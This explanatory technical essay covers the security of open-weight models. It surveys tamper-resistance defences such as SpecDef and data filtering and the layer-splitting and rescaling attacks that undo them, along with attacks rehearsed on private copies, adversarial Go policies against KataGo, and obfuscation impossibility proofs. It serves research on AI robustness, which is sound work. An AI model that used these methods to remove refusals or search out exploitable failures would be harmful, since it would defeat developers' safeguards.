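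The defence, called SpecDef, creates such a direction without changing what the model computes. A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a huge number and inserts a new matrix after each modified matrix to cancel the effect.

Suppose part of a network multiplies its input x by 2 and then by 1, with these single numbers standing in for weight matrices. Changing the weights to 2,000,000 and 0.000001 leaves every output the same, but the same change to the second weight now affects the output a million times as much. If the loss is half the squared error and x = 1, the curvature with respect to the second weight is the square of the first weight, so it rises from 4 to 4 trillion.

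On an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B, multiplying the singular values by 10,000 made the attacker's training diverge at every step size tested. The model's scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, even with much larger multipliers. Three training methods that take curvature into account also failed once the multiplier was high enough. However, SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including for legitimate purposes.

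An attacker who recognises SpecDef can multiply each pair of matrices back together. A developer might find a way to disguise the pairs, so Rosati and colleagues proved a more general result. Let M be the largest singular value in a network with n weight matrices. An attacker can reduce the largest singular value to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1)n layers. The attacker replaces each matrix with k matrices that multiply to give the original and divides the stretching equally among them.

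For example, take M = 1,000,000, k = 3 and n = 10:

M^(1/k) = 1,000,000^(1/3) = 100

(k − 1)n = 2 × 10 = 20.

The attacker adds 20 layers, so the network has 30 matrices instead of 10. Three matrices that each stretch by 100 together stretch by 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000, so the function stays the same. But no single matrix stretches by more than 100, so the attacker can use a much larger step size.

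Raising M doesn't help the developer much, because the number of layers the attacker has to add grows with the logarithm of M. If M were a million times larger, at 10^12, the attacker could still get the maximum down to 100 by choosing k = 6, which means adding 50 layers instead of 20.

Rosati and colleagues found that applying SpecDef to every layer of a language model with 360 million weights roughly doubled the model's size.

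| Multiplier used by the defence | Size of the model after the attack, relative to the defended model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | About 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | About 10 times |

In the most demanding case, training needed 9.3 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 1.6, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Many consumer graphics cards have that much memory. A tenfold increase would be a more serious problem for someone attacking a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but a government could probably afford it.

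A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. A developer can raise the curvature without limit, while keeping the model's function the same, only through the weight matrices. Layer splitting therefore works against any defence of this kind. The proof assumes that inputs are bounded in size and that the network's other components do not greatly amplify the numbers passing through them, which is roughly true of standard designs. Splitting provably makes the singular values smaller, but the evidence that the attacker's training then succeeds comes from the experiments.

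SpecDef has the same flaw as defences for image classifiers that relied on obfuscated gradients. It interferes with the standard search for a harmful version of the model, but that version is just as close to the original as before. Rosati and colleagues recommend it only for preventing accidents, such as a customer unintentionally training the refusals away.

### The same model can train at different speeds

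Filtering and unlearning, by contrast, aim to leave an attacker with less information to recover. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that limiting how much information a released model contains about a dangerous subject cannot, by itself, guarantee that retraining it will take at least a certain number of steps.

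They measure information with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about another. Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer Y equals X. The model outputs aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about Y.

An attacker who trains this model on the squared error minimizes the loss ½(a − 1)². At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time. One step is enough because the input already contained everything needed for the answer, and training only had to make the model use it. An attacker may therefore need just one training step even when the model has zero information about the answers.

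Conversely, a model can keep all the information but be slower to retrain. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and trains with a step size of ½ on one harmful example whose label Y is +1 or −1. The weight becomes 0.5Y. Three harmless examples with the label 0 then halve it three times, to 0.0625Y. The sign of the weight still reveals Y completely, but the model's output is now close to 0, so an attacker has to move the weight further than if the harmful example had come last.

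Rosati and colleagues also give a more general argument that applies to real language models. In an attention step, the model uses one set of weights to compute queries and another to compute keys, then multiplies the queries by the keys. If someone multiplies all the query weights by a constant and divides all the key weights by the same constant, the products don't change, so the model's outputs don't either.

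Rescaling the weights does change the speed of training. Suppose a query weight q is 2 and a key weight k is 3, so their product is 6. Rescaling them to 8 and 0.75 gives the same product. A small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to q² + k², which is 13 before rescaling and about 64.6 after, so the same step size moves the product about five times as far.

The original and rescaled models produce identical outputs, so those outputs contain the same information. A guarantee based on that information would have to hold even for the version that trains fastest, and an attacker can rescale the weights in a single pass before training. In one run on a small language model that had undergone unlearning, rescaling cut the training needed to recover the lost ability from 280 steps to 25.

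### Testing the filtered models again

Rosati and colleagues then applied the rescaling to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, using 293 steps of plain gradient descent, and set aside 100 questions for testing.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the 100 other questions | Median steps to reach 60% in training |
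|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling eliminated the gap of about ten percentage points between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model slower to train than the filtered one, without removing any data. They conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* results "simply" from how the developers happened to scale the weights.

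The results do not support such a strong conclusion. On the 100 questions the models had not trained on, rescaling closed a little more than half of the gap, and the filtered model remained six points behind. That difference is uncertain, because the test was small and the researchers ran each condition only three times, changing only the order of the training examples between runs. They also used a single attack budget, so the results don't show whether more training would have closed the gap or widened it again.

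The attack was also very different from the original. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps and tested them on questions that were hard to guess. Rosati and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own questions for 293 steps and did not remove those a model can guess from the answer choices. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to take the test. The filtered model scored 45.3% on new questions, no better than the 46% a model can get by always choosing the longest answer.

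O'Brien and colleagues had already checked another explanation for their results, that filtering had left their models with too little practice at multiple-choice questions. They gave an unfiltered model and one with the milder filter more practice on almost 100,000 questions from other subjects. Both improved by only about two points, and the filtered model remained well behind. This makes it more likely that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, but it does not address the scaling of the weights.

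To measure how well a filtered model resists tampering, evaluators now have to test it at several scalings and report the fastest attack. Rosati and colleagues do not claim that filtering is useless, since a filtered model may still be slow to retrain at every scaling. Proving that it is slow would take assumptions about how the attack proceeds, as well as a measurement of what the model knows at release. Their argument applies most directly to plain gradient descent, and they leave open what happens with training methods that rescaling does not affect.

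Both theoretical papers are about the speed of training and assume that the attacker can read and change every weight. The February paper also excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or distill one. Neither considers a model released in a form that people can run but not read, a case that would concern the secrecy of code.

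## Predicting a model's behaviour from a private copy

An unmodified copy of a model computes the same function as the deployed original, so an attacker can try an attack on the copy first and see how the original is likely to respond. The model's owner can't log, limit or ban these trials.

### Searching where nobody is counting

Suppose a model fails on one random input in a million, and a service suspends any account after 100 suspicious queries. If every attempt looks suspicious and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one failure in N attempts is

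1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

| Where the attacker searches | Attempts | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 accounts | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| Private copy | 10 million | 99.995% |

The attacker would need 100,000 accounts to do as well through the service as with the private copy. After finding a failure on the copy, the attacker sends the service one query, which is within the limit of 100 queries.

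An attacker can reliably predict a failure from a private copy only if the failure depends on the input alone. Language models usually pick tokens at random, so a failure can also depend on which tokens happen to be picked. If a prompt produces a bad answer once in a million samples, the attacker can measure that rate on the copy but can't make the original give the bad answer on the next try. The attacker would still have to send the prompt to the service a million times on average.

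### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even 10 million private trials have only a 1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. Someone with the weights can try to estimate such probabilities in other ways.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would rank a particular token highest on random inputs of a specified kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion (2^32) samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

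The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They draw inputs x from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common than it is under the original distribution p, then correct for this by weighting each occurrence by p(x)/q(x). Suppose a model fails exactly when a certain token comes first, which happens in one input in a million. If the attacker puts that token first in half of the samples, each failure counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the average over all samples is one in a million. A few dozen samples are then enough for a rough estimate. Wu and Hilton used gradients to work out which tokens to favour, so their version requires the weights.

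Another of the paper's methods estimates how likely a failure is without searching for one. It records the model's activations just before the last layer, splits each into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

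An attacker would usually prefer importance sampling because it finds inputs that make the model fail, while recombining activations gives only a probability of failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Such an estimate helps an attacker less than a developer who wants to know how safe a model is.

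*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, while recombining activations tended to overestimate. The paper's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If six thresholds each let through a tenth of the remaining cases, the overall probability is (1/10)^6, or one in a million. This method's estimates were less biased than recombination's, but their errors varied more from token to token. Recombination still scored better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates.

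*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model fails when the failure depends on random draws. The method generates many replies to the same prompt in parallel. At intervals, it groups the unfinished replies by the model's activations, copies some from the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting each reply's weight in the final estimate to compensate. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of the method needed less than half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy, but a version that grouped replies by a toxicity score throughout needed more than two and a half times as many as plain sampling.

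*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without sampling, but its networks had random, untrained weights. None of these results shows that an attacker could reliably estimate the probability of one-in-a-billion failures in a large commercial model.

### A Go program that predicts its opponent

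An attacker can also use a copy to predict how a model will respond over a long series of moves. The main experiment involves Go, a board game in which players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. The program uses these numbers to search possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

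Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. When a normal Go program searches ahead, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network. It could therefore look for moves that KataGo would answer badly, even if a good player would have no trouble with them.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days on one GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Once the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

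They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also beat the original program, without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
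| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs beat the adversary, so it was exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues had used a similar method against AlphaZero, another Go program, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). According to Wang and colleagues, that earlier attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

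The adversary's predictions were usually incomplete, because it used KataGo's network but did not reproduce KataGo's search. Reproducing the search multiplies the compute needed to train and run the adversary by KataGo's number of visits, but it can help a great deal. Against KataGo with eight visits, the first adversary won 15% of games when it used only the network for its predictions and 88% when it simulated the full search. An attacker with a perfect copy may therefore lack the compute to make perfect predictions if the original does a lot of computation before each decision.

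### Why this was gray-box access

An ordinary opponent sees only the moves KataGo plays. Wang and colleagues also let their adversary get the network's move probabilities for any position, any number of times, but did not let it use the weights. They call this gray-box access. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers could have given the adversary those too, but they chose to test a weaker attacker.

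An attacker with the weights could also compute gradients, observe the network's activations or start training the adversary from KataGo's weights. The last option might not help, because it could just produce a stronger Go player. The researchers wanted the adversary to explore unusual strategies, which a random start encourages.

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured how much seeing a target's activations helps an adversary in a simulated football game. They trained adversaries against 20 target players and gave some of the adversaries access to the target's activations at every step. Those adversaries did as well after 5 million steps as the others did after 50 million. Adversaries that saw only the target's action probabilities and its estimate of how the game was going also did better than those with black-box access, but by less.

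Black-box access can still be enough to beat a model. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) described opponents that beat game-playing programs after training against them as black boxes, for less than 3% as many steps as the programs themselves had trained.

### Other programs and later defences

Without retraining, the second Go adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it kept mispredicting its new opponents' moves.

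The general strategy transferred much better. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and also beat Leela Zero.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started including positions from the ring attack in its training. By May 2023 the old adversary was losing almost every game. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the updated networks, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

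In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and retraining KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different network design.

| Defended program | KataGo or new program's visits | New adversary's win rate |
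|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used versions of the ring attack. Another adversary exploited a new weakness in the December 2023 version to win 91% of games at 512 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) proposes a network that combines the old and new designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026, too recently for these studies to cover.

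The defences look better if the attacker has only an old version of the model. The original adversary never beat the retrained KataGo, and it won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, although that program had not trained against the attack. The new adversaries succeeded because they could practise on the defended programs. Updating a model can therefore make an attack practised on the old version fail, at least until the attacker gets access to the new one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the program while an adversary is learning to exploit it.

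### The secrets that remain

An attack on a Go-playing model is unusually easy to rehearse on a private copy because both players see the whole board. A deployed language model's behaviour also depends on information outside its weights, some of which the attacker may not have. Such information can work like a cryptographic key only if it stays secret while the system uses it and is easy to replace.

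| What the attacker may not know | Can the owner keep it secret? | Can the owner refresh it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Yes | Yes, for every token |
| Numerical differences between machines | Only if the attacker lacks similar hardware | Not reliably |
| Hidden instructions | Partly, since they affect every reply | Yes, by rewriting them |
| Conversation history | Only from people outside the conversation | It changes with each conversation |
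| Tool results | Only if the data is private | They change as the data changes |
| Outside filters | Partly, since attackers can test them | Yes, without retraining the model |
| Updated weights | Until they leak | Yes, but retraining costs money |

The random draws used to sample tokens are the most like a key. If an attacker can predict each token of a reply with 90% probability, the chance of predicting all of a 100-token reply is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The service makes new draws for every reply with very little computation, and if its random number generator is good, the attacker can't use old draws to predict the next ones.

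Even if the original model's random draws are secret, an attacker can use the copy to estimate how likely each output is. If the copy gives a harmful answer in 30% of trials, the attacker can expect to need three or four attempts on average to get one from the original. The attacker can also look for inputs that work whatever the draw, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random versions of an image to defeat randomized classifiers.

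Different machines can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes how they round. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding 0.003 to 8 twice leaves the total at 8, but adding the two 0.003s together first raises it to about 8.008. These differences rarely matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the reply. The owner can't rely on them for security, because an attacker may be able to use the same hardware and software.

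Hidden instructions are easy to change, but a private copy helps an attacker guess them. The attacker can run the copy with different instructions and see which ones produce replies closest to the service's. Even without finding the exact wording, the attacker can look for an attack that works with all the likely versions.

An attacker who is the user knows the conversation history. When the model is working for someone else, for instance by reading that person's email, the attacker has to plan for many possible histories. Similarly, an attacker can repeat a public web search but not a query to a private database. Some tools also give the attacker a way to influence the model, because anyone can publish a web page that it might read.

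Filters outside the model enforce the owner's rules better than safeguards inside it, because the attacker has to test them through the service, where the owner can count suspicious queries. The private copy still helps the attacker, who can use it to get the rest of the attack working and then use live queries only to get past the filter.

### When both sides have the same model

These secrets become especially important when AI agents negotiate or trade. Suppose a seller's agent has instructions not to go below either $800 or $900, and the buyer, who thinks the two limits equally likely, has a copy of the model. In private trials, the agent lowers its price after a first low offer 60% of the time with the $800 limit and 20% of the time with the $900 limit. If the real agent lowers its price, the probability that its limit is $800 rises to

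0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

If the same rates apply independently to a second offer and the agent lowers its price again, the probability becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 90%. The buyer can then test offers on a copy with the $800 limit to see which approach gets the lowest price.

The seller could reduce this leak by keeping the limit out of the agent's instructions and having a separate program approve or reject each deal. Randomness can help too. In a game where two players each pick heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ, a player who follows a fixed rule will lose every round to someone with a copy. A player who tosses a fair coin will lose only half the rounds on average, even if the opponent knows exactly how the player decides.

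Being predictable can also benefit both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) cites theoretical work in which agents that can read each other's code cooperate by simulating each other. To do this in a real negotiation, each side would need to know the other's instructions as well as have the same model.

The Go and football experiments show that predicting an opponent can be a large advantage, but not how large it would be in a negotiation. In both games the adversary could see the position its target was responding to, whereas a negotiator with a copy of the other side's model lacks the private instructions that model was given.

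## The proof that perfect obfuscation is impossible

A developer who wants people to run a program without being able to read it could use an obfuscator, a compiler that preserves what the program computes and tries to hide how. If the obfuscator were perfect, someone with the whole obfuscated program (white-box access) could learn no more than someone who could only query it (black-box access). Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (journal version 2012).

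### What a perfect obfuscator has to do

Barak and colleagues set three conditions for an obfuscator O that turns a program P into a program O(P). The first is that O(P) computes the same function as P.

The second condition is polynomial slowdown: O(P) can be at most polynomially longer and slower than P. If the limit were the square of the original length, a program of 1,000 bits could grow to a million bits. This condition rules out replacing a program with a table of all its answers, which could hide an AES key but would be enormous.

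The third condition, the virtual black-box property, is that an attacker with the code of O(P) can efficiently work out only what someone could also efficiently work out by querying P. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) illustrates this with a program that contains a credit card number. No obfuscator can hide the number if the program prints it whenever the user enters 0, but the obfuscated program must not reveal the number if it appears only in a programmer's comment.

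The formal version compares two algorithms. The attacker A reads the code of O(P) and outputs one bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about P. The simulator S has only an oracle for P and the length of P, written |P|. For every efficient A there must be an efficient S such that, for every program P,

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1]| ≤ α(|P|).

Here S^P means that S can query P, 1^|P| is a string of |P| ones that gives S the length of P, and α is a negligible function. If A answers "yes" 90% of the time after reading the code, S has to answer "yes" almost exactly 90% of the time without reading it.

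Limiting the attacker to one bit of output makes the condition easier to meet. An attacker who could output anything might output O(P), and a simulator usually can't produce a working copy of a program from queries. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version of the condition because proving it impossible also rules out the stronger versions.

### Two programs that share their secrets

The proof starts with two secret strings, a and b, each made of k random bits. A program C returns b if its input is a, and k zeros otherwise:

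C(x) = b if x = a, and 00…0 otherwise.

Another program, D, takes the code of any program E as its input and tests whether E turns a into b:

D(E) = 1 if E(a) = b, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker has obfuscated versions of both. The attacker runs O(D) with the code of O(C) as its input. O(C) must still return b on input a, no matter how thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled C, so O(D) always outputs 1. The attacker doesn't need to understand any of the code or know a or b.

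Suppose someone replaces C with Z, a program that returns k zeros on every input. The attacker repeats the same steps, but now the output is 1 only if b is all zeros. With 128-bit secrets, this has probability 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. The attacker can therefore tell C from Z almost perfectly.

Someone who can only query the programs has almost no chance of telling them apart. A query to C returns zeros unless the input is a, which a guess matches with probability 2^−128. A query to D must contain the code of a program, and this person doesn't have the code of C. A program they write themselves also has only a 2^−128 probability of turning a into b. After q queries to either program, the probability of having received anything but zeros is at most q/2^128.

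If 10,000 computers each made a billion queries a second for ten years, they would make about 3.2 × 10^21 queries. Their chance of getting even one useful answer would be roughly one in 10^17.

| | With C and D | With Z and D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the attacker, who has the code, outputs 1 | 1 | 2^−128 |
| Probability that the simulator, which has only oracles, outputs 1 | p | Within about 10^−17 of p |

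A successful simulator would have to match the attacker in both columns, so p would have to be close to both 1 and 0. The best compromise, p = 1/2, is wrong by about a half in each column. The obfuscator therefore fails the virtual black-box condition, whatever method it uses.

Barak and colleagues trace this to a basic difference between a program and an oracle. A program is a short description of a function, and its holder can give that description to another program as input. Someone with only an oracle can collect answers but has no such description to use as input.

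Some programs never finish, so D runs E for a fixed number of steps and returns 0 if E is still running. Polynomial slowdown guarantees that O(C) finishes within that number of steps if the number is chosen suitably.

### Joining the two programs

The definition is about obfuscating one program at a time, and the attack so far uses two. Barak and colleagues joined C and D into a program F with one extra input bit that selects between them:

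F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x).

An attacker with the code of O(F) makes two copies, fixes the extra bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and runs the second copy on the first. Querying F gives the same information as querying C and D separately. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length.

The argument doesn't yet work for circuits, which have a fixed number of logic gates and accept inputs of a fixed length. When the attacker fixes one input bit of O(F), the resulting circuit is about as large as O(F) itself. Its description is longer than the input that the D half can accept, so the attacker can't feed it to that half.

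Barak and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker feed in the circuit one gate at a time. They replaced D with three functions that share a secret encryption key:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt | A position i between 1 and k | An encryption of bit i of a |
| Apply a gate | Two encrypted bits and a type of gate, such as AND | An encryption of the gate's output |
| Check | k encrypted bits | The secret a, if the bits decrypt to b |

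The attacker asks for the encrypted bits of a, then works through the circuit for C, using the gate function to compute each gate's encrypted output. The final output is an encryption of b, which the attacker submits to the check function. The attacker receives a in return and confirms that C does not return all zeros on input a. For 128-bit secrets and a circuit of a million gates, the attack takes 1,000,129 calls, and each call's input is short regardless of the circuit's size.

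Someone with only oracles can also get the encrypted bits of a, but has no list of C's gates to apply to them. The oracle for C accepts only unencrypted inputs, and if the encryption is secure, the encrypted bits reveal nothing useful about a.

Secure encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that these exist, but no one has proved it. Barak and colleagues didn't need this assumption for obfuscators that run efficiently, because an efficient obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function. Obfuscating a program that contains a hidden bit would be easy, but recovering the bit from the result would be hard. If one-way functions don't exist, efficient obfuscators can't exist either, and if one-way functions do exist, the proof applies.

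### From one bit to the whole program

The basic attack reveals only one bit, but Barak and colleagues extended it to recover an entire program. They added a component that, on the secret input a, returns the code of the three encryption functions and another secret string. An attacker with any circuit that computes the same function can find a as before, run the circuit on a to get the rest, and rebuild the original source code exactly. This takes time roughly proportional to the square of the circuit's running time. Someone with only an oracle can't efficiently distinguish even one chosen bit of the code from a coin toss.

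The attack works on every reasonably short program that computes the function, so it doesn't matter how the obfuscator produced that program. If one-way functions exist, even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time fails. It also fails if it only has to hide one agreed bit from one known attacker, or only has to succeed on a small but non-negligible share of these programs.

### Obfuscators that make mistakes

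An obfuscator might disrupt the attack by making the program occasionally give a wrong answer. Barak and colleagues considered obfuscators for which the obfuscated program gives the right answer on each input with probability at least 1 − ε, where the probability comes from the obfuscator's random choices.

Even rare mistakes could defeat the attack, because the attacker's calls to the gate function depend on the circuit for C, which the obfuscator also produces. The obfuscator could therefore place its mistakes on exactly those calls. To prevent this, Barak and colleagues modified the gate function so that the attacker can always get a fresh random encryption of each result. The obfuscator can then predict only the two hidden bits and the type of gate. These have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possible combinations, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most 64ε per call. With a million gates and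 ε = 10^−9, the attack would fail at most about 6% of the time.

This result doesn't cover obfuscators whose output only has to be correct on most inputs, such as 99% of inputs chosen at random. Bitansky and Paneth, in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, later extended the impossibility to obfuscated programs that agree with the original only on some distribution of inputs. Their proof assumes that trapdoor permutations exist, which are functions that are easy to reverse only with a secret.

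Security proofs often treat a hash function as a random function that everyone can query. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth proved that perfect obfuscation remains impossible when the obfuscator and the obfuscated program can both query such a function.

### Simple circuits and ordinary cryptography

Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't help much. Barak and colleagues showed that their counterexample can be written as a constant-depth threshold circuit, if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, and constant depth means that the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. The counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A class of programs too simple to include the counterexample would therefore also exclude much of cryptography.

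The proof also shows that an old idea for building public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it, doesn't work in general. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested taking a cipher with one secret key and publishing an incomprehensible version of its encryption program. Barak and colleagues constructed a secure cipher for which this fails, because anyone can recover the key from any program that encrypts with it. No obfuscator can therefore turn every secret-key cipher into public-key encryption, although public-key encryption does exist.

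They did the same for digital signatures, which a signer produces with a secret key and others use to check that a message is genuine. Start with any secure signature scheme and a program P from the counterexample, and let s be a secret string that someone can compute from P's source code but not from queries. The new signature on a message m has three parts:

(the ordinary signature on m, P(m), key ⊕ s).

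The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the key is 1010 and s is 0110, the last part is 1100, and combining 1100 with s again gives back 1010. Someone who sees only signatures can't recover the key, because s looks random to them. But anyone with a program that produces these signatures, however scrambled, can recover P, use it to compute s, and then find the key.

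A similar argument applies to software watermarks, the marks a vendor hides in each customer's copy to trace leaks. An attacker can rebuild the original source code of a program like P from a marked copy, and the rebuilt version has no mark. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no watermarking scheme can protect every program whose function is hard to learn from queries.

### Attackers with side information

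These counterexamples are artificial, since no one would design a signature scheme that publishes a masked copy of its key. Goldwasser and Kalai's *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005) proved impossibility results for more natural functions, assuming the attacker has some extra information.

Attackers often have side information. In one of Goldwasser and Kalai's examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. Later, she gives him another that decrypts only messages about recruiting. Both contain the same key, so each program is side information about the other. A useful obfuscator should ensure that Bob learns no more from the two programs than he could from one of them and an oracle for the other.

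Goldwasser and Kalai's main argument relies on an obfuscated program being a compact description of its function. Suppose f is a pseudorandom function with 128-bit outputs, and its obfuscated version O(f) is a million bits long. The outputs of f on 10,000 fixed inputs total 1.28 million bits, but O(f) can reproduce all of them. Someone with only oracle access to f can request the same outputs but can't compress them into a million bits. The outputs look random, and fewer than one in 2^279,000 random tables of this size can be produced by a program that short.

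The side information is a locked program containing a secret bit. It releases the bit to anyone who submits a program of at most a million bits that gives the correct 10,000 outputs. The attacker submits O(f) and gets the bit, but the simulator has no such program to submit.

This works only if no one can read the bit directly from the locked program, so the locked program also needs obfuscation. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore proved that if side information can depend on the hidden program, either no obfuscator works for locked programs of this kind, or none works for any family of functions whose outputs are this hard to compress. Such families include all pseudorandom functions, as well as secure encryption and randomized signature algorithms that get their randomness from a pseudorandom function.

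They also proved an unconditional result for side information that someone fixes before choosing the program to hide. It covers a narrower set of programs, those that compute a cryptographic function only for users who supply the solution to a puzzle. For example, a program might sign a user's identity only if the user proves ownership of it by supplying a secret number.

In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) replaced the locked program with witness encryption, which lets anyone who has a solution to a puzzle decrypt a message. If witness encryption exists, perfect obfuscation is impossible for every family whose outputs are this hard to compress when the attacker has related side information. They reached the same conclusion for side information fixed in advance, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation,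 a weaker kind that only prevents efficient attackers from telling apart equal-sized programs that compute the same function. If that weaker kind exists, perfect obfuscation fails for much of ordinary cryptography.

A real attacker is unlikely to have a message locked in exactly this way. But Bitansky and colleagues showed that the same limits apply without side information if the definition requires a universal simulator, one that works for any attacker whose code it receives. The original definition requires only that some simulator exists for each attacker, even if no one can find it. Under that definition, someone might break an obfuscated program in practice without revealing how to solve the hard problem its security was supposed to rest on.

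### What the proof leaves open

Barak and colleagues proved that some functions are impossible to hide, using a counterexample they call "somewhat contrived". Their theorem rules out a general method for hiding the key in an implementation of any cipher, but it doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to protect. For example, it doesn't rule out hiding the key in an implementation of AES.

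Perfect obfuscation is easy for any function that someone can learn exactly from a reasonable number of queries, because the source code reveals nothing more than the queries do. For example, if a program adds a secret number to its input, one query reveals the number.

Password checks are a more useful example. A login program accepts one string and rejects all others, which makes it a point function. It can store a scrambled version of the password that is hard to reverse, scramble whatever the user types in the same way, and compare the two, so it doesn't have to contain the password itself.

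Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, proved that a version of this method works under the strong assumption that there is a scrambling function attackers can reverse only slightly more often than by guessing. Wee also shows that something similar is necessary, because no one could obfuscate point functions if an algorithm were noticeably better than exhaustive search at finding an input that makes a circuit output 1. Wee doesn't argue that the assumption is reasonable.

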